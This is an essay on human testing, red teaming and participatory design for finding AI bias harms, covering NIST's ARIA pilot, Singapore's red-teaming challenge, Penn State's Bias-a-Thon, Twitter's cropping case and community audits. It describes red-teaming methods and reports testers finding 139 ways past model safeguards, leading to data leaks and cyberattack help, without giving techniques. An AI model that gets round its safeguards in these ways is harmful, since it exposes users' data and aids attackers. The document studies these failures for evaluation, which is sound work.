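# Human-in-the-Loop Testing and Participatory Design for Finding AI Harms, and Their Limits

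## The two methods and the harms they look for

In human-in-the-loop testing, people look for faults in an AI system by probing, rating or reviewing its outputs, before or after release. In participatory design, the people who will use a system or feel its effects help design it and have some share in the decisions. People turn to both methods because engineers working alone tend to miss harms that others would have seen. The methods differ in what outsiders can do. A tester can report that a benefits office's chatbot gives disabled claimants bad advice, while a participant in the design can also argue that the office should drop the chatbot and hire more staff.

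### Testers, users and reviewers

The most deliberate kind of human-in-the-loop testing recruits people to test a system. Some testers do red teaming, a structured exercise in which they try to make the system behave badly so that others can record its faults. Others, called field testers, use the system as an ordinary person would, and raters score the output. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) used both approaches in a pilot evaluation of chatbots. The chatbots had three tasks: to discuss a television series without spoiling the plot, to plan a meal around someone's diet, and to plan a trip. These tasks stood in for more serious ones. For example, a red teamer who got a chatbot to reveal a plot twist had found a weakness that might also expose private or dangerous information. Field testers chatted until they had what they wanted, then filled in a questionnaire.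 NIST also ran fixed lists of prompts without human testers.

The choice of test made a large difference. One meal-planning application scored 6.3 out of 10 for risk with fixed prompts, 3.4 in red teaming and 2.8 in field testing. This order is surprising because only the red teamers were trying to do damage. The fixed prompts may have scored higher because they piled up awkward demands that few people would think of combining (a nut allergy, then a coeliac guest, then a request for cheese). Raters also found it hard to judge whether a chatbot had broken its guardrail, the rule on what it may share and what it must withhold. Before calibration, 111 of their 741 answers to that question were "unable to determine".

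After release, users find faults without being asked. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen and colleagues, 2021) gave a name to this practice, in which users detect, work out and question a system's harmful behaviour while using it. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) cites cases in search engines, review sites and machine translation where users drew attention to problems that expert auditors had missed. Nobody plans who looks or at what, which is probably why users find things that experts don't. It also means that harms no user recognises go unreported.

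A decision reviewer sees an AI recommendation about a case and makes or confirms the decision, as a caseworker does with a flagged benefit claim. European law relies heavily on this role. From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system, *Article 14* of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. The European Data Protection Supervisor, or EDPS (2026), warns that oversight works only as well as its design and practice allow. NIST (2022) considers it "not a recipe for success" to assume that human control or awareness will remedy bias, because most human bias is unconscious.

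### Participatory design and its union origins

*Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) traces participatory design to projects that researchers ran with Scandinavian trade unions in the 1970s, when skilled workers feared that computers would make their jobs less skilled. A core principle is mutual learning, in which designers learn how people do the work now and those people learn what the technology could do.

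The early projects learned by trial whether researchers or workers should direct the research. When the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union began its own research in 1970, it took the conventional approach, in which researchers investigated and local unions served as reference groups. According to Ehn's *Scandinavian Design*, the union people could do nothing with the findings, so the project had local unions pick the problems and researchers assist them. This led to agreements that gave workers' representatives access to documentation on new computer systems, first at one workplace in 1974 and then nationally in 1975. It also led to a new kind of shop steward for data matters.

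The clearest example of where the workers' influence came from is a locomotive repair shop in Örebro, Sweden, where they got a hearing because they could hold up a new planning system. The State Railways wanted the system to break each repair into tiny timed steps, such as fetching tools, going to the carriage, crawling into position and removing the cotter pin. Management put union representatives on its project groups, but Ehn judges their chances of influencing the design there "more or less illusory", since the basic question of how the shop would plan its work never reached the agenda. The union then set up its own investigation, with 14 members and help from outside researchers. It concluded that the system had to stop until the two sides had an agreement on its design and use. The national union backed that demand, and management officially accepted it. In new planning groups, the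 repair workers drew up an alternative in which everyone would learn every task and teams would plan their own work.

The Nordic Graphic Workers' Union initiated UTOPIA, the best known of these projects, in 1981. Newspapers were about to move page make-up and image processing onto computers, and the union wanted tools that would build on its members' skills. Five union members worked with researchers in Stockholm and Aarhus, according to Bødker, Ehn and colleagues in *Co-operative Design*. Diagrams of information flows did not help the group, but mock-ups did. These included a cardboard laser printer and wooden mice, with slides in place of screens. The graphic workers could now lay out a page on equipment that did not exist yet and notice what was wrong with it. The resulting system was tested at the Stockholm newspaper *Aftonbladet*, but the supplier ran short of capital and sold the rights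 before finishing the product. Bødker and colleagues consider the method and what the workers learned to be the main results.

All this relied on bargaining power. From 1977 a Swedish law required employers to negotiate with the local union before any major change in production, although the employer kept the final decision if talks failed. Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, argue that the union made participation in UTOPIA meaningful because its power did not depend on the institution it was trying to influence. Ehn's history mostly supports this, and his first lesson is that a participatory approach to design is not sufficient for democracy at work. But even strong unions got less than they hoped for. Bødker and colleagues concede that in the early 1980s the work itself did not really become more rewarding. A union also does not represent everyone affected. Göransdotter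 (2024) points out that the graphic workers' union in effect kept unskilled workers out of the trade by steering the design towards tools for experts.

The usual scale for how much power participants have comes from American city planning. Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, drew on federal programmes for poor neighbourhoods and arranged participation on eight rungs. On the bottom two, manipulation and therapy, officials set out to "educate" or "cure" the people taking part. Arnstein calls the next three, informing, consultation and placation, tokenism, because people may be heard and may even advise, but officials keep the right to decide. Only on the top three, partnership, delegated power and citizen control, can people negotiate with the officials or outvote them. At one meeting in Providence, Rhode Island, black representatives noticed that a plan gave four playgrounds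 to the white half of a neighbourhood and two to theirs. A city official replied with a long technical account of costs per square foot, and the meeting endorsed the plan. Arnstein admitted that the ladder simplifies, and that real programmes might need 150 rungs. The ladder underlies the more recent complaint of participation-washing, which means presenting consultation as shared power when the participants could not change the decision.

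Some methods have features of both testing and participatory design. In a community audit, members of a group that a system affects examine its harms themselves. The audit is testing if they only report faults, but it comes much closer to participatory design if they also choose what to examine and can require the system's owner to act on the results.

### Three kinds of harm

Allocative harm means unfairly withholding a good, such as a job or a benefit, or unfairly imposing a burden, such as an investigation. A hiring tool that ranks men's résumés above those of equally qualified women causes allocative harm. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022), a literature review, credits Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach with bringing the idea into machine learning.

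Representational harm means stereotyping, demeaning or erasing a group in what a system says or shows. It can happen without anyone losing a job or a payment. Katzman and colleagues (2023), in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, give the example of an image search for "doctor" that returns more men than women. The damage is to what people believe about a group, and so to the group's standing. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) therefore separates the system's behaviour from the harm, which is the effect of that behaviour in the world. A tester can see the search results, but not how years of seeing such results affect a girl's idea of who becomes a doctor.

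Structural bias is disadvantage produced by institutions, past decisions and the purpose of a system, and it can persist when no single output looks wrong. NIST's 2022 report calls something close to it systemic bias, and notes that it requires no conscious prejudice, only a majority following existing rules. For example, a city might send most of its benefit investigators to one poor district for years. Its records would then contain many errors from that district and few from elsewhere, and a model trained on them would send investigators back there. Every flag may point to a real oddity, and a careful reviewer might approve them all, while similar oddities across town go unexamined.

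The categories overlap in practice. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* found more than one type of harm in about 80% of the articles it coded.

### Finding a harm and fixing it

Three separate questions apply to each of these methods: whether it can detect a harm, whether anyone acts on the finding, and whether the action reaches the structural causes. A method can do well on one and fail on another. At Örebro, the representatives on management's groups could object freely, but the consultants went on developing the system. Pandey and Saxena describe the same gap between input and action in American public agencies today, where communities take part, officials document what they said, and the agency deploys the system largely unchanged.

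Action can also leave the cause of a harm in place. A search company can rebalance its pictures of doctors without changing who gets into medical school. The city with the lopsided records could remove the district from its model's inputs, but the records would still come from the old investigations.

### Counting errors

Whether a system treats two groups unequally depends partly on how the difference is measured. In an invented example, a welfare office uses a model to flag applications for investigation. Two groups have 1,000 applicants each. Some applications contain errors, and the model catches 70% of these in each group. It also flags people who did nothing wrong.

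| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Applicants with real errors | 100 | 200 |
| Rightly flagged | 70 | 140 |
| Wrongly flagged | 90 | 120 |
| False positive rate | 90 of 900, or 10% | 120 of 800, or 15% |
| False discovery rate | 90 of 160, or 56% | 120 of 260, or 46% |
| False positive share | 90 of 1,000, or 9% | 120 of 1,000, or 12% |

The false positive rate is the share of flagged people among those who did nothing wrong. The false discovery rate is the share of people who did nothing wrong among those the model flagged. The false positive share is the number of wrongly flagged people divided by the number of people in the group.

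Group B is worse off on the first and third measures and better off on the second. An honest applicant in group B is one and a half times as likely to be wrongly investigated as an honest applicant in group A. But a flagged file from group B is more likely to contain a real error than one from group A. The office and its critics could therefore each cite a true statement that supports their position.

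This happens because group B contains twice as many real errors. Let *p* be the share of a group with real errors, *t* the share of those the model catches, and *f* the false positive rate. The share of the group wrongly flagged is then *f*(1 − *p*), and the false discovery rate is *f*(1 − *p*) / (*f*(1 − *p*) + *tp*). This is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.07), or about 56%, for group A and 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.14), or about 46%, for group B. The extra correct flags in group B increase the denominator and lower the rate, even though the model wrongly flags honest people there more often. Because fairness measures can conflict in this way, choosing one partly means deciding whose complaint counts.

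The measures also need different records. A reviewer who works through the flagged files and learns how each investigation ended could eventually estimate the false discovery rate. With the number of people in each group, the reviewer could also estimate the false positive share. The false positive rate is harder to get because it requires the number of people with nothing wrong, including those nobody investigated. To estimate it, an office has to check a sample of the applications its model did not flag.

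People who accept all these definitions may still disagree about which method deserves the effort. Defenders of human testing say that testers find faults a system's builders did not anticipate, often early enough to fix them. Others want the people affected to define the harm, because outsiders may see a harm without recognising it. Sceptics think participation achieves little unless participants have the power to change or stop the system. Advocates of population audits, which use records of many cases to compare outcomes or errors across groups, reply that some unfairness shows up only in the totals, no matter who is looking.

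## The case for human testers

A fixed test is a list of questions written in advance, usually with a rule for marking the answers. It finds the harms its writer thought of. A person can also follow up on an odd answer, or use the system for something not on the list. GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* quotes Mark Przybocki of NIST, who expects human testers to find effects "not known ahead of time".

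People also know the place they live in, which matters a good deal for bias. In a 2024 exercise in Singapore, a chatbot helped the owner of a Tokyo start-up argue that engineers from South Asia should dress like their Japanese colleagues. It wrote one pitch for a male co-founder, about the firm's reputation and competitiveness, and another for a female co-founder, about inclusion and team morale. Neither pitch contains an insult or a factual error, so a filter for offensive language would probably pass both. The tester reported the difference between them. (The tester's note has nothing on the chatbot's willingness to help with the dress code, which the engineers might have minded more.)

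The organisers of a public red-teaming event at the 2023 DEF CON hacker conference gave a similar reason for inviting outsiders. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* reproduces a text in which they argue that social harms are hard to define without context, and that a large group of testers supplies some of it.

### How a public exercise works

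Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) ran its red teaming exercise in November and December 2024 with Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organises evaluations of AI systems. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes the exercise from recruitment to results.

IMDA first recruited 54 experts, mostly in languages, culture and society, with help from partner institutes in China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam. Few of the experts knew much about AI. Before travelling to Singapore, they attended online workshops, where they voted on the kinds of bias that mattered most in their own country. Each was asked to bring at least ten examples. The organisers started from a widely used benchmark, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, whose questions reflect English-speaking American society.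 The Indian experts added caste and the South Koreans added physical appearance. The Vietnamese experts chose age. Because Vietnamese society gives older people more respect, they were worried about prejudice against the young, which a test that looked only for prejudice against the old would have missed.

The scenarios came next. Each country's team got three of four language models, from Anthropic, Meta, Cohere and AI Singapore. The models had code names so that a company's reputation would not sway the testers. The organisers told the testers to behave like ordinary users and not use hacking tricks. In one round the testers wrote in English but drew on local names, holidays and customs, and in the other they wrote in a language of their region.

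Testers flagged biased answers and wrote down their reasons. An accepted flag earned three points if the bias appeared after one message, two points after two messages and one point after three. Conversations of four or more messages earned nothing. Teams got bonus points for covering several kinds of bias, for finding many cases of one kind and for originality. The organisers favoured short exchanges because they wanted to turn the results into automatic tests, and single questions are easier to reuse.

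Human annotators then accepted or rejected each flag. They had half a day of training, which included cases on the border between fact and prejudice. Staff linked to IMDA marked the English round, and an annotator from each country marked the round in its own language. IMDA and Humane Intelligence settled disputes. A follow-up online round drew another 308 people from seven countries.

| Round | Answers flagged | Flags accepted | Share accepted |
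|---|---|---|---|
| In person, English | 829 | 408 | 49% |
| In person, regional languages | 1,380 | 927 | 67% |
| Online, all languages | 3,104 | 1,887 | 61% |

Safeguards may well be weaker outside English, as IMDA infers from the gap between the first two rows, but these figures can't establish it. The percentages are shares of flagged answers, and nobody counted the answers testers didn't flag. Different people also marked the two rounds, so stricter marking in English would produce the same gap. IMDA warns that the testers' command of each language affected the result. The finding that 86% of the accepted cases in the in-person rounds took only one message also calls for caution, because the points system rewarded single-message cases.

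The individual cases are better evidence than the percentages. One model wrote a scene with three Singaporean prisoners and gave them names that matched local stereotypes about which ethnic group gambles, which drinks and which takes drugs. Another described a Chinese family's weekend in which the father took the children to a national park and the mother did the housework. Answers in Hindi associated the regions of Bihar and Kashmir with crime. Most of this is representational harm. A Singaporean would recognise the stereotypes in the prisoners' names far faster than a test designer in California.

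Some of the accepted cases are weaker than these. IMDA notes that a model forced to choose between two groups may simply pick whichever comes first, and the exercise included no check with the order reversed. Testers also disagreed with annotators about what counts as bias. One tester objected that a model had suggested only cities in Bihar to a Bihari man looking for a partner. IMDA says that penalizing the model for this may be unfair, because many Indians do look for a partner from their own region. Annotators disliked having to choose between "harmful" and "not harmful", and some wondered whether a sliding scale would suit such cases better. Because testers sent different messages to different models, nobody can use the results to rank them.

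As the last step, IMDA published the counts, many of the conversations, the instructions to testers and annotators, and a list of limitations, so outsiders can check its reasoning and repeat the exercise elsewhere.

### Exercises that could hardly find bias

Humane Intelligence helped run two American exercises in the same autumn, with scenarios that left much less room for bias to appear. In *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) describe all three events and argue that other governments could copy the model. Several of these researchers work for the organisers, so they are partly assessing their own work.

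The first was the red-teaming part of NIST's pilot evaluation, ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI). Any adult living in the United States could join, and 457 people enrolled. They tried to make three language models fail in scenarios about television plots, meals and travel. Afterwards they answered a questionnaire about how many attempts they had made, how many had worked and how much effort it took. NIST also asked whether any harmful output had fallen outside the scenario, which at least gave testers a place to report harms nobody had planned for.

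Of the three scenarios, only the meal planner had any stated link to bias. In its instructions, NIST calls the planner a stand-in for the risks of personalisation, "such as harmful bias". A red teamer succeeded if the planner recommended food that the user had ruled out, or held back food advice that the user had asked for. This tests whether a system follows what a user has told it. Success did not depend on comparing the answers that different users got, so the test can't reveal whether the system treats people differently because of their race or sex, even with many more than 457 testers.

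The second exercise took place in October 2024 at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and information security. The organisers picked the testers from the 30 highest scorers in the ARIA event and divided them into two teams. The teams attacked products submitted by four owners of AI models, trying to produce failures in six categories from NIST's list of generative AI risks. They also judged whether the list was a useful guide. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which relies on reporting by WIRED, says the teams found 139 ways past the systems' safeguards. The resulting harms included leaks of personal data and help with cyberattacks. Some of the risk categories turned out to be too vague to use.

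Harmful bias is on NIST's full list, but Kennedy and colleagues do not name the six categories the teams used. The organisers never published the full report. According to WIRED's sources, officials held it back to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. The exercise may therefore have found a lot of bias or none. In any case, the way testers were selected makes it likely that their findings repeat earlier ones, because a high score in ARIA showed that someone could break a guardrail, which is a different skill from noticing a stereotype.

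### What lay people have found

Penn State University's Bias-a-Thon tested whether people without technical training could find bias in AI tools by asking ordinary questions. For three weeks in late 2023, students and staff could submit a screenshot of a biased answer from any publicly available AI tool, with an explanation of the bias. Fifty-two people sent in 75 valid entries, most of which showed answers from ChatGPT. An expert panel and community votes decided the winners, and first prize was $1,000.

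The organisers did not define bias for the entrants. Guo, Venkit and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing AI Bias by Crowdsourcing*, later interviewed nine of them about what they had been looking for. Most talked about stereotypes, or about groups that the answers left out. One defined bias more broadly, as any unjustified preference, and had found a chatbot choosing to hire a chatbot over a data science student. A standard list of protected groups would be unlikely to include that case.

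Chatbots vary their answers, so a single screenshot may show a fluke. Guo and colleagues therefore retested the entries. They set aside nine, mainly for low quality, put the other 66 into a standard form, and ran them on several families of models at ten levels of randomness. In 35 entries, the model had to choose between two options, which the researchers presented in shuffled order. If the model picks the first option *a* times and the second *b* times, the score is the difference between *a* and *b* divided by *a* + *b*. An even split gives 0, and nine answers against one give 0.8. In the other 31 entries, the model wrote a story or a description, and a second language model judged whether the text contained the bias the entrant had reported.

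Fifty-three entries held up, 80% of those the researchers reran and 71% of all submissions. A high score means a model keeps making the same choice, and a person still has to decide whether that choice is unfair. But most entrants had found a regular pattern without any training in how to look for one.

The eight kinds of bias included familiar ones, such as gender, race, age and disability. The winning entry showed a less familiar bias, based on appearance. According to Penn State's *Lay intuition as effective at jailbreaking AI chatbots as technical methods*, models judged a person with clear skin more trustworthy than one with acne, and a person with high cheekbones more employable than one with low cheekbones. Such a bias could become an allocative harm if an employer used the model to compare candidates.

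The university's headline is overstated, however, because Guo and colleagues compared the entrants' strategies with those that experts describe in the existing literature, rather than having both groups attack the same models. Lay people can also miss bias. Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data* describes another experiment, in which participants failed to notice the bias in training data where every happy face was white and every unhappy face was Black.

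The best-known discovery by users dates from September 2020, when people on Twitter noticed that the site's automatic cropping often favored white faces over Black faces in previews of photographs containing both. They tested this in public by posting pictures with the faces in different positions. Twitter's researchers then measured the effect over many pairs of images and found a modest preference for white faces and a larger one for women over men. In 2021 the company largely stopped cropping photographs automatically on its phone apps.

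That summer Twitter also ran a bias bounty, paying outsiders to find bias as software companies pay for reports of security flaws. The winner showed that the cropping model favoured faces that looked slimmer, younger and lighter-skinned. As at Penn State two years later, entrants in an open competition found a bias about looks that went beyond the race and sex comparisons experts usually begin with. The cropping case also shows how the work can be divided between users, who spotted the pattern, and the company's researchers, who had access to the model and measured the pattern's size.

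### People against automated tests

A proper comparison would give human testers and an automated test the same system and budget, and count the biases each found. None of the exercises above did this. NIST's pilot came closest, but its published scores measure how well the applications did their job, not how biased they were.

In two of NIST's three worked examples, people found more problems than the fixed prompts did. The travel planner scored 0.7 with fixed prompts, 2.9 in red teaming and 2.4 in field testing, and the television guide scored 2.3, 3.6 and 4.3. In the third example, the meal planner, the fixed prompts found more. Each application's overall score is the highest of its three scores, so a weakness that only one method exposes still counts in full. That seems sensible when the methods give such different results about which application has a problem.

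The field tests also show what users overlook. Annotators who read the travel conversations rated them 3.1 for risk, while the users who had held them gave answers worth only 1.7. The pattern was reversed for the television guide, where annotators gave 3.6 and users' answers were worth 5.0. A plausible explanation is that anyone can recognise a spoiler, whereas a traveller may not learn that a route is wrong until they reach the bus stop. These are single examples and may reflect only a few testers, but bias probably also includes some cases that users notice and others that they miss.

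One drawback of human testing is its cost. IMDA calls the work of testers and annotators "very resource-intensive" and is looking for ways to automate it. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) think much of what is now called red teaming could be automated. A fixed test is also repeatable. An office can run the same thousand questions on every new version of a model to see whether anything has changed, which no group of volunteers can do week after week.

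Part of the case for human testers has also weakened. People can follow up on an odd answer, which a fixed list of prompts doesn't allow, but current AI agents can do that too, and they don't get tired. But agents can't easily replace people's local knowledge. An agent might guess that an office joke in Busan would offend someone, and whoever builds the test would still need a person from Busan to say whether the guess was right. So the strongest argument for human testers is that they find new kinds of harm, which others can then turn into automatic tests. IMDA plans to build such tests from its own data, and Guo and colleagues did something similar when they reran the students' entries.

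### No agreed standard of success

Critics of red teaming doubt that the term refers to a single practice. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Michael Feffer and colleagues compared earlier exercises and found that they differed in their purpose, what they tested, who did the testing and what happened to the results. A company can therefore say it has red-teamed a product without telling the public much. Feffer and colleagues worry that the practice may become security theatre, which reassures people without making them safer. Majumdar and colleagues reported the same lack of consensus a year later.

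Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red-teaming for Generative AI* (2024) warns that vague aims can also steer testers towards the risks that are easiest to explore. For *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues interviewed 26 people and observed three public events. They ask who gets to decide what counts as bad behaviour by a model, and whether red teaming protects the public or just uses them as a resource.

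Defenders can reply that the methods are improving. IMDA's *Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) agrees that red teaming lacks a systematic method and offers the Singapore procedure as a starting point for others. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red Teaming*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the 2024 event at DEF CON a step in the right direction because of its greater attention to process and rigour. A written procedure helps the next team define the risks and train the annotators, but it doesn't settle what a good result would be. If 54 experts find 1,335 biased answers, that could reflect a bad model or a good set of experts.

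A better reply is that the objection applies only when red teaming is used to certify that a system is safe. An exercise can't do that without a shared standard, and a company that treats a weekend of testing that found no problems as proof of safety deserves the criticism. But a developer can act on a confirmed fault, such as the stereotype in the prisoners' names, whatever the scope of the exercise. The objection still applies to the ARIA scenarios, where hundreds of people took part in good faith in an exercise that could barely have detected racial bias. A reader who knew only that NIST had "red-teamed" the models might assume that someone had checked for it.

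### Harms that develop over time

Cha (2026), in *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing*, objects that most tests start without any user history. Many chatbots now adapt to each user's past behaviour and preferences, so they have no single way of behaving for a tester to examine. An audit in a fresh session, with no memory of earlier conversations, shows only how the system treats a new user.

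Cha describes a user who at first enjoys food recommendations from their own culture. As the user learns more about stereotyping, the same recommendations may start to feel reductive, even though no single one was wrong and the system may not have changed. Two people from the same group might also react differently to the same answer, so consulting a panel of representatives at the start of a project would not settle which answers are acceptable.

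The Singapore rules completely excluded such harms from testing. Testers earned no points for a fourth message and had to open a new conversation after every success. NIST's field testers could talk for as long as they liked, but each session covered one task.

This is a sound criticism of how organisers run their exercises, but it doesn't favour fixed tests, which usually start from an empty memory too. People who have used a product for months are best placed to notice a slow change, and organisers could recruit them to test on their own accounts. That would be expensive and would expose many private conversations to the organisers.

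Cha recognizes these burdens and thinks they fall unevenly. People whom the system already suits have little to correct, while others have to keep objecting and may have to reveal sensitive facts about themselves to explain what was wrong. Cha therefore proposes letting users mark a harmful answer when it appears, and adopt or adapt other users' descriptions so that nobody has to explain everything from scratch. A mark would record how one person took the answer, without deciding for everyone else whether it was harmful. Cha concedes that the company running the system could still ignore the marks.

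*Identifying Harm* is a position paper with no experiment, so it doesn't establish how common these slow harms are or whether the marking scheme would catch them. Some effects of personalisation can also be found quickly. Cha cites research in which a GPT model recommended *Black Panther* more often to users with names associated with Black people, which testers can detect by comparing results for different names. Cha's approach would be needed only for harms that depend on one person's history, and it covers only those that the person can recognise and report.

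## The case for letting affected people define the harm

In Singapore, a tester could flag an answer as biased, but an annotator decided whether the flag counted. Supporters of participatory design want the people a system affects to decide what counts as harm, before anyone writes a test.

One argument for letting affected people define the harm is that they can recognize harms other raters would miss. *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) describes a blind person who asks a chatbot how to cook an egg. The chatbot recommends touching the hot pan. Another user, who feels unsafe leaving the house, asks for everything that could go wrong outside and gets a thorough list. A rater who checked whether the list was polite, accurate and relevant would probably pass it, but someone with agoraphobia would see that it reinforces the fear that prompted the question.

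The rest of the case is about democracy. Elmqvist and colleagues hold that people who use AI or live with its consequences should have a say at every stage, from the first idea to changes after release. This argument doesn't depend on participants finding anything new. Even if a developer already had a complete list of harms, the people affected could still disagree about which were worth risking. The claim about knowledge is easier to test, because researchers can check whether participants report harms that developers had missed.

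### Experiences without a name

The claim about knowledge has a well-known counterpart in the philosopher Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), which identifies two ways of wronging people as knowers. Testimonial injustice happens when listeners believe a speaker less because of prejudice. Hermeneutical injustice happens when people struggle to make sense of an experience, or to explain it to others, because no shared concept fits it. This is an injustice rather than just bad luck when the concept is missing because their group had little part in forming society's shared concepts.

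*Transparency Politics and Its Limits* (Clanchy, 2023) retells Fricker's main example, the story of Carmita Wood, an administrative assistant in a physics laboratory at Cornell University. A professor kept touching Wood, and the stress gave her chronic pain in one arm. Her request for a transfer failed, so she quit in 1974 and applied for unemployment benefits. When an official asked why she had left, she could say only that her reasons were "personal", and the office rejected her claim. In 1975 she told her story to a feminist discussion group, whose members had all experienced something similar. They decided to hold a public meeting about the behaviour, and because they needed a name for it to advertise the meeting, they settled on "sexual harassment".

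Fricker attributes the gap to women's small part in journalism, politics, academia and law, where many concepts take shape. The men who dominated those professions had nothing to gain from a concept of sexual harassment. Clanchy (2023), in *Whose Hermeneutical Marginalization?*, draws on the philosopher Rachel Fraser to explain that a name changes the conclusions a listener is likely to draw. The official would probably not have concluded that Wood deserved benefits if she had said "he made me uncomfortable", but might have if she had said "he sexually harassed me".

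The categories on an AI company's complaint form could have a similar effect. Suppose the form offers "offensive", "false" and "dangerous". The user who got the list of outdoor dangers might tick none of them, and whoever read the complaint would see an unhappy customer. If the form had a category for answers that worsen a mental health problem, the same complaint would go to someone who could treat it as a safety fault.

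Participants can supply such a category only if they have it. Fricker thought that Wood could not make sense of her treatment even to herself, but Clanchy notes that critics find this hard to reconcile with Wood's decision to approach a feminist group. The dispute matters for design because, if Fricker is right, a researcher who asked Wood in 1974 to list the problems at her workplace might have missed the biggest one. A willing listener could have learned a lot from her if she understood her treatment and only lacked a word that the official would recognise.

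Affected people sometimes have their own words for a harm and sometimes lack them. *Moving Towards Epistemic Autonomy* (2025) describes communities that create their own vocabulary, and faults researchers for failing to take it seriously. But according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice*, before post-partum depression became widely understood, even the women who had it could not make sense of it. *Surfacing and Applying Meaning* (2026), on LGBTQ+ people in Taiwan, points out that exclusion can keep people from forming concepts, finding them or applying them, so a person may never have come across the right word even though their community has one.

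Wood's group found a name for the harm by comparing experiences, which suggests that a good method brings affected people together and gives them time to talk. A questionnaire with a fixed list of harms would be a poor substitute, even if every respondent came from the affected group.

Better concepts aren't always the best remedy, though. Clanchy points out that with a generous basic income, Wood would not have needed an official to understand her. People can also have good reasons for not wanting others to understand them, which matters for any method that asks them to describe what hurt them.

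### A community audit in 90 minutes

*Queering the Audits* (Pranav, Valentine and colleagues, 2026) describes a community audit that the organisation Queer in AI ran as a workshop at EurIPS 2025, an AI conference. Sixteen queer participants worked in four groups. The organisers gave each group a written scenario about a type of AI system and tried to match the scenario to the group's expertise.

The session began with a short talk on four categories of harm, which two researchers had originally devised to classify online risks to children. Content covers what a system produces, labels or promotes. Conduct covers the behaviour it encourages in users and operators. Contact covers the connections it makes or breaks between people. Contract covers the terms on which people use the system or work for it.

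The groups then had 30 minutes to fill in a worksheet covering five stages of development: problem definition, data collection, model development, deployment and evaluation. Each stage came with questions, such as who had decided that the problem needed solving and whose data the developers had included. The groups looked for harms in the four categories and proposed remedies. They spent another ten minutes choosing their main findings, which they presented to the whole room along with one question for the developers. Everyone then discussed what the four cases had in common.

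| Scenario | One harm the group described | Where the group placed the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health chatbot for queer youth, trained on therapy transcripts | Advice that treats being queer as an illness | Transcripts from a profession with little diversity |
| Free chatbot that earns money from personalised ads | Casino ads for a user who has mentioned a gambling problem | A business model that treats confidences as advertising data |
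| System that removes "sexually explicit" images | Removal of posts by drag performers | The definition of "sexually explicit" |
| Labelling of hateful content by low-paid workers | Labels that mark queer health discussions as harmful | A forced choice between "harmful" and "not harmful" |

The image moderation group described harms in all four categories. The content harm is that the system removes pictures of queer people more readily than similar pictures of others, which a tester could find by checking its decisions. The group also described creators who censor themselves in advance (conduct), young people who lose a place to meet others like them (contact) and users who can't find out why a post disappeared or contest the decision (contract). A list of wrongly removed images would show none of these other three harms. The self-censorship would even make the system look better, because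 the pictures it might have removed would never reach it.

In all four cases, participants traced harms to problem definition and data collection. They concluded that auditing outputs alone misses the root causes. The workshop is weak evidence for this conclusion, though it may well be true. Participants had only a description of a system and no outputs to examine, so they could hardly have found the causes anywhere else. The descriptions also included some of the answers, since the second scenario already described how the chatbot made money by using people's disclosures to target ads. Pranav and colleagues acknowledge that the shared worksheet may have led the groups to similar findings.

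Pranav and colleagues acknowledge other limits too. The participants all came from one conference and had technical backgrounds in AI, so the audit doesn't show what a queer teenager without that background would notice. The scenarios described types of system instead of deployed products, which makes the findings harder to act on. No one ran an ordinary technical audit of the same systems for comparison, so Pranav and colleagues can't show that the community found harms such an audit would miss, only that its findings fit patterns already in the literature. This is a serious gap for the claim about knowledge. If researchers had already documented the harms, the developers' problem may have been that they didn't read the research or didn't care.

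Besides collecting complaints, the groups identified a possible benefit and an obstacle to reporting harm. Those who examined the mental health chatbot pointed out that it might do more good than harm for a young person who has no sympathetic therapist nearby, or who would be in danger if they saw one. A developer working only from a list of harms might withdraw the product and leave that person without support. The labelling group noticed that some queer workers live in countries that criminalise them and can't report what the job does to them without risking prosecution. An open invitation to describe their experience would therefore not help these workers.

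### Disabled people write the test

*DisaBench*, by Kim, Tanase and Mallon at Microsoft, comes closer to a fair test of the claim about knowledge, because disabled people judged what real models had produced. More than 100 disabled people joined five online workshops and described failures they had met when using AI. A smaller group of disabled contributors and red teamers then turned these into twelve categories of harm. A proposed category was dropped if the people it concerned didn't recognise it as a harm.

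Because a category also had to be visible in the models' outputs, the contributors could veto a harm but couldn't add one that no output would reveal. For example, a benefits office that replaces its staff with a chatbot may do disabled claimants a good deal of harm even if the chatbot never gives a bad answer.

The team wrote 175 prompts, about half of them ordinary questions and the rest deliberate provocations, and put them to Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, xAI's Grok-3 and Microsoft's Phi-4. Four people with experience of disability rated the 525 answers without knowing which model had written each one. Two of them rated each answer, and a fifth rater settled disagreements. The raters judged 124 answers (24%) harmful. Even the ordinary questions led to harmful answers about one time in seven. The most common fault was stereotyping.

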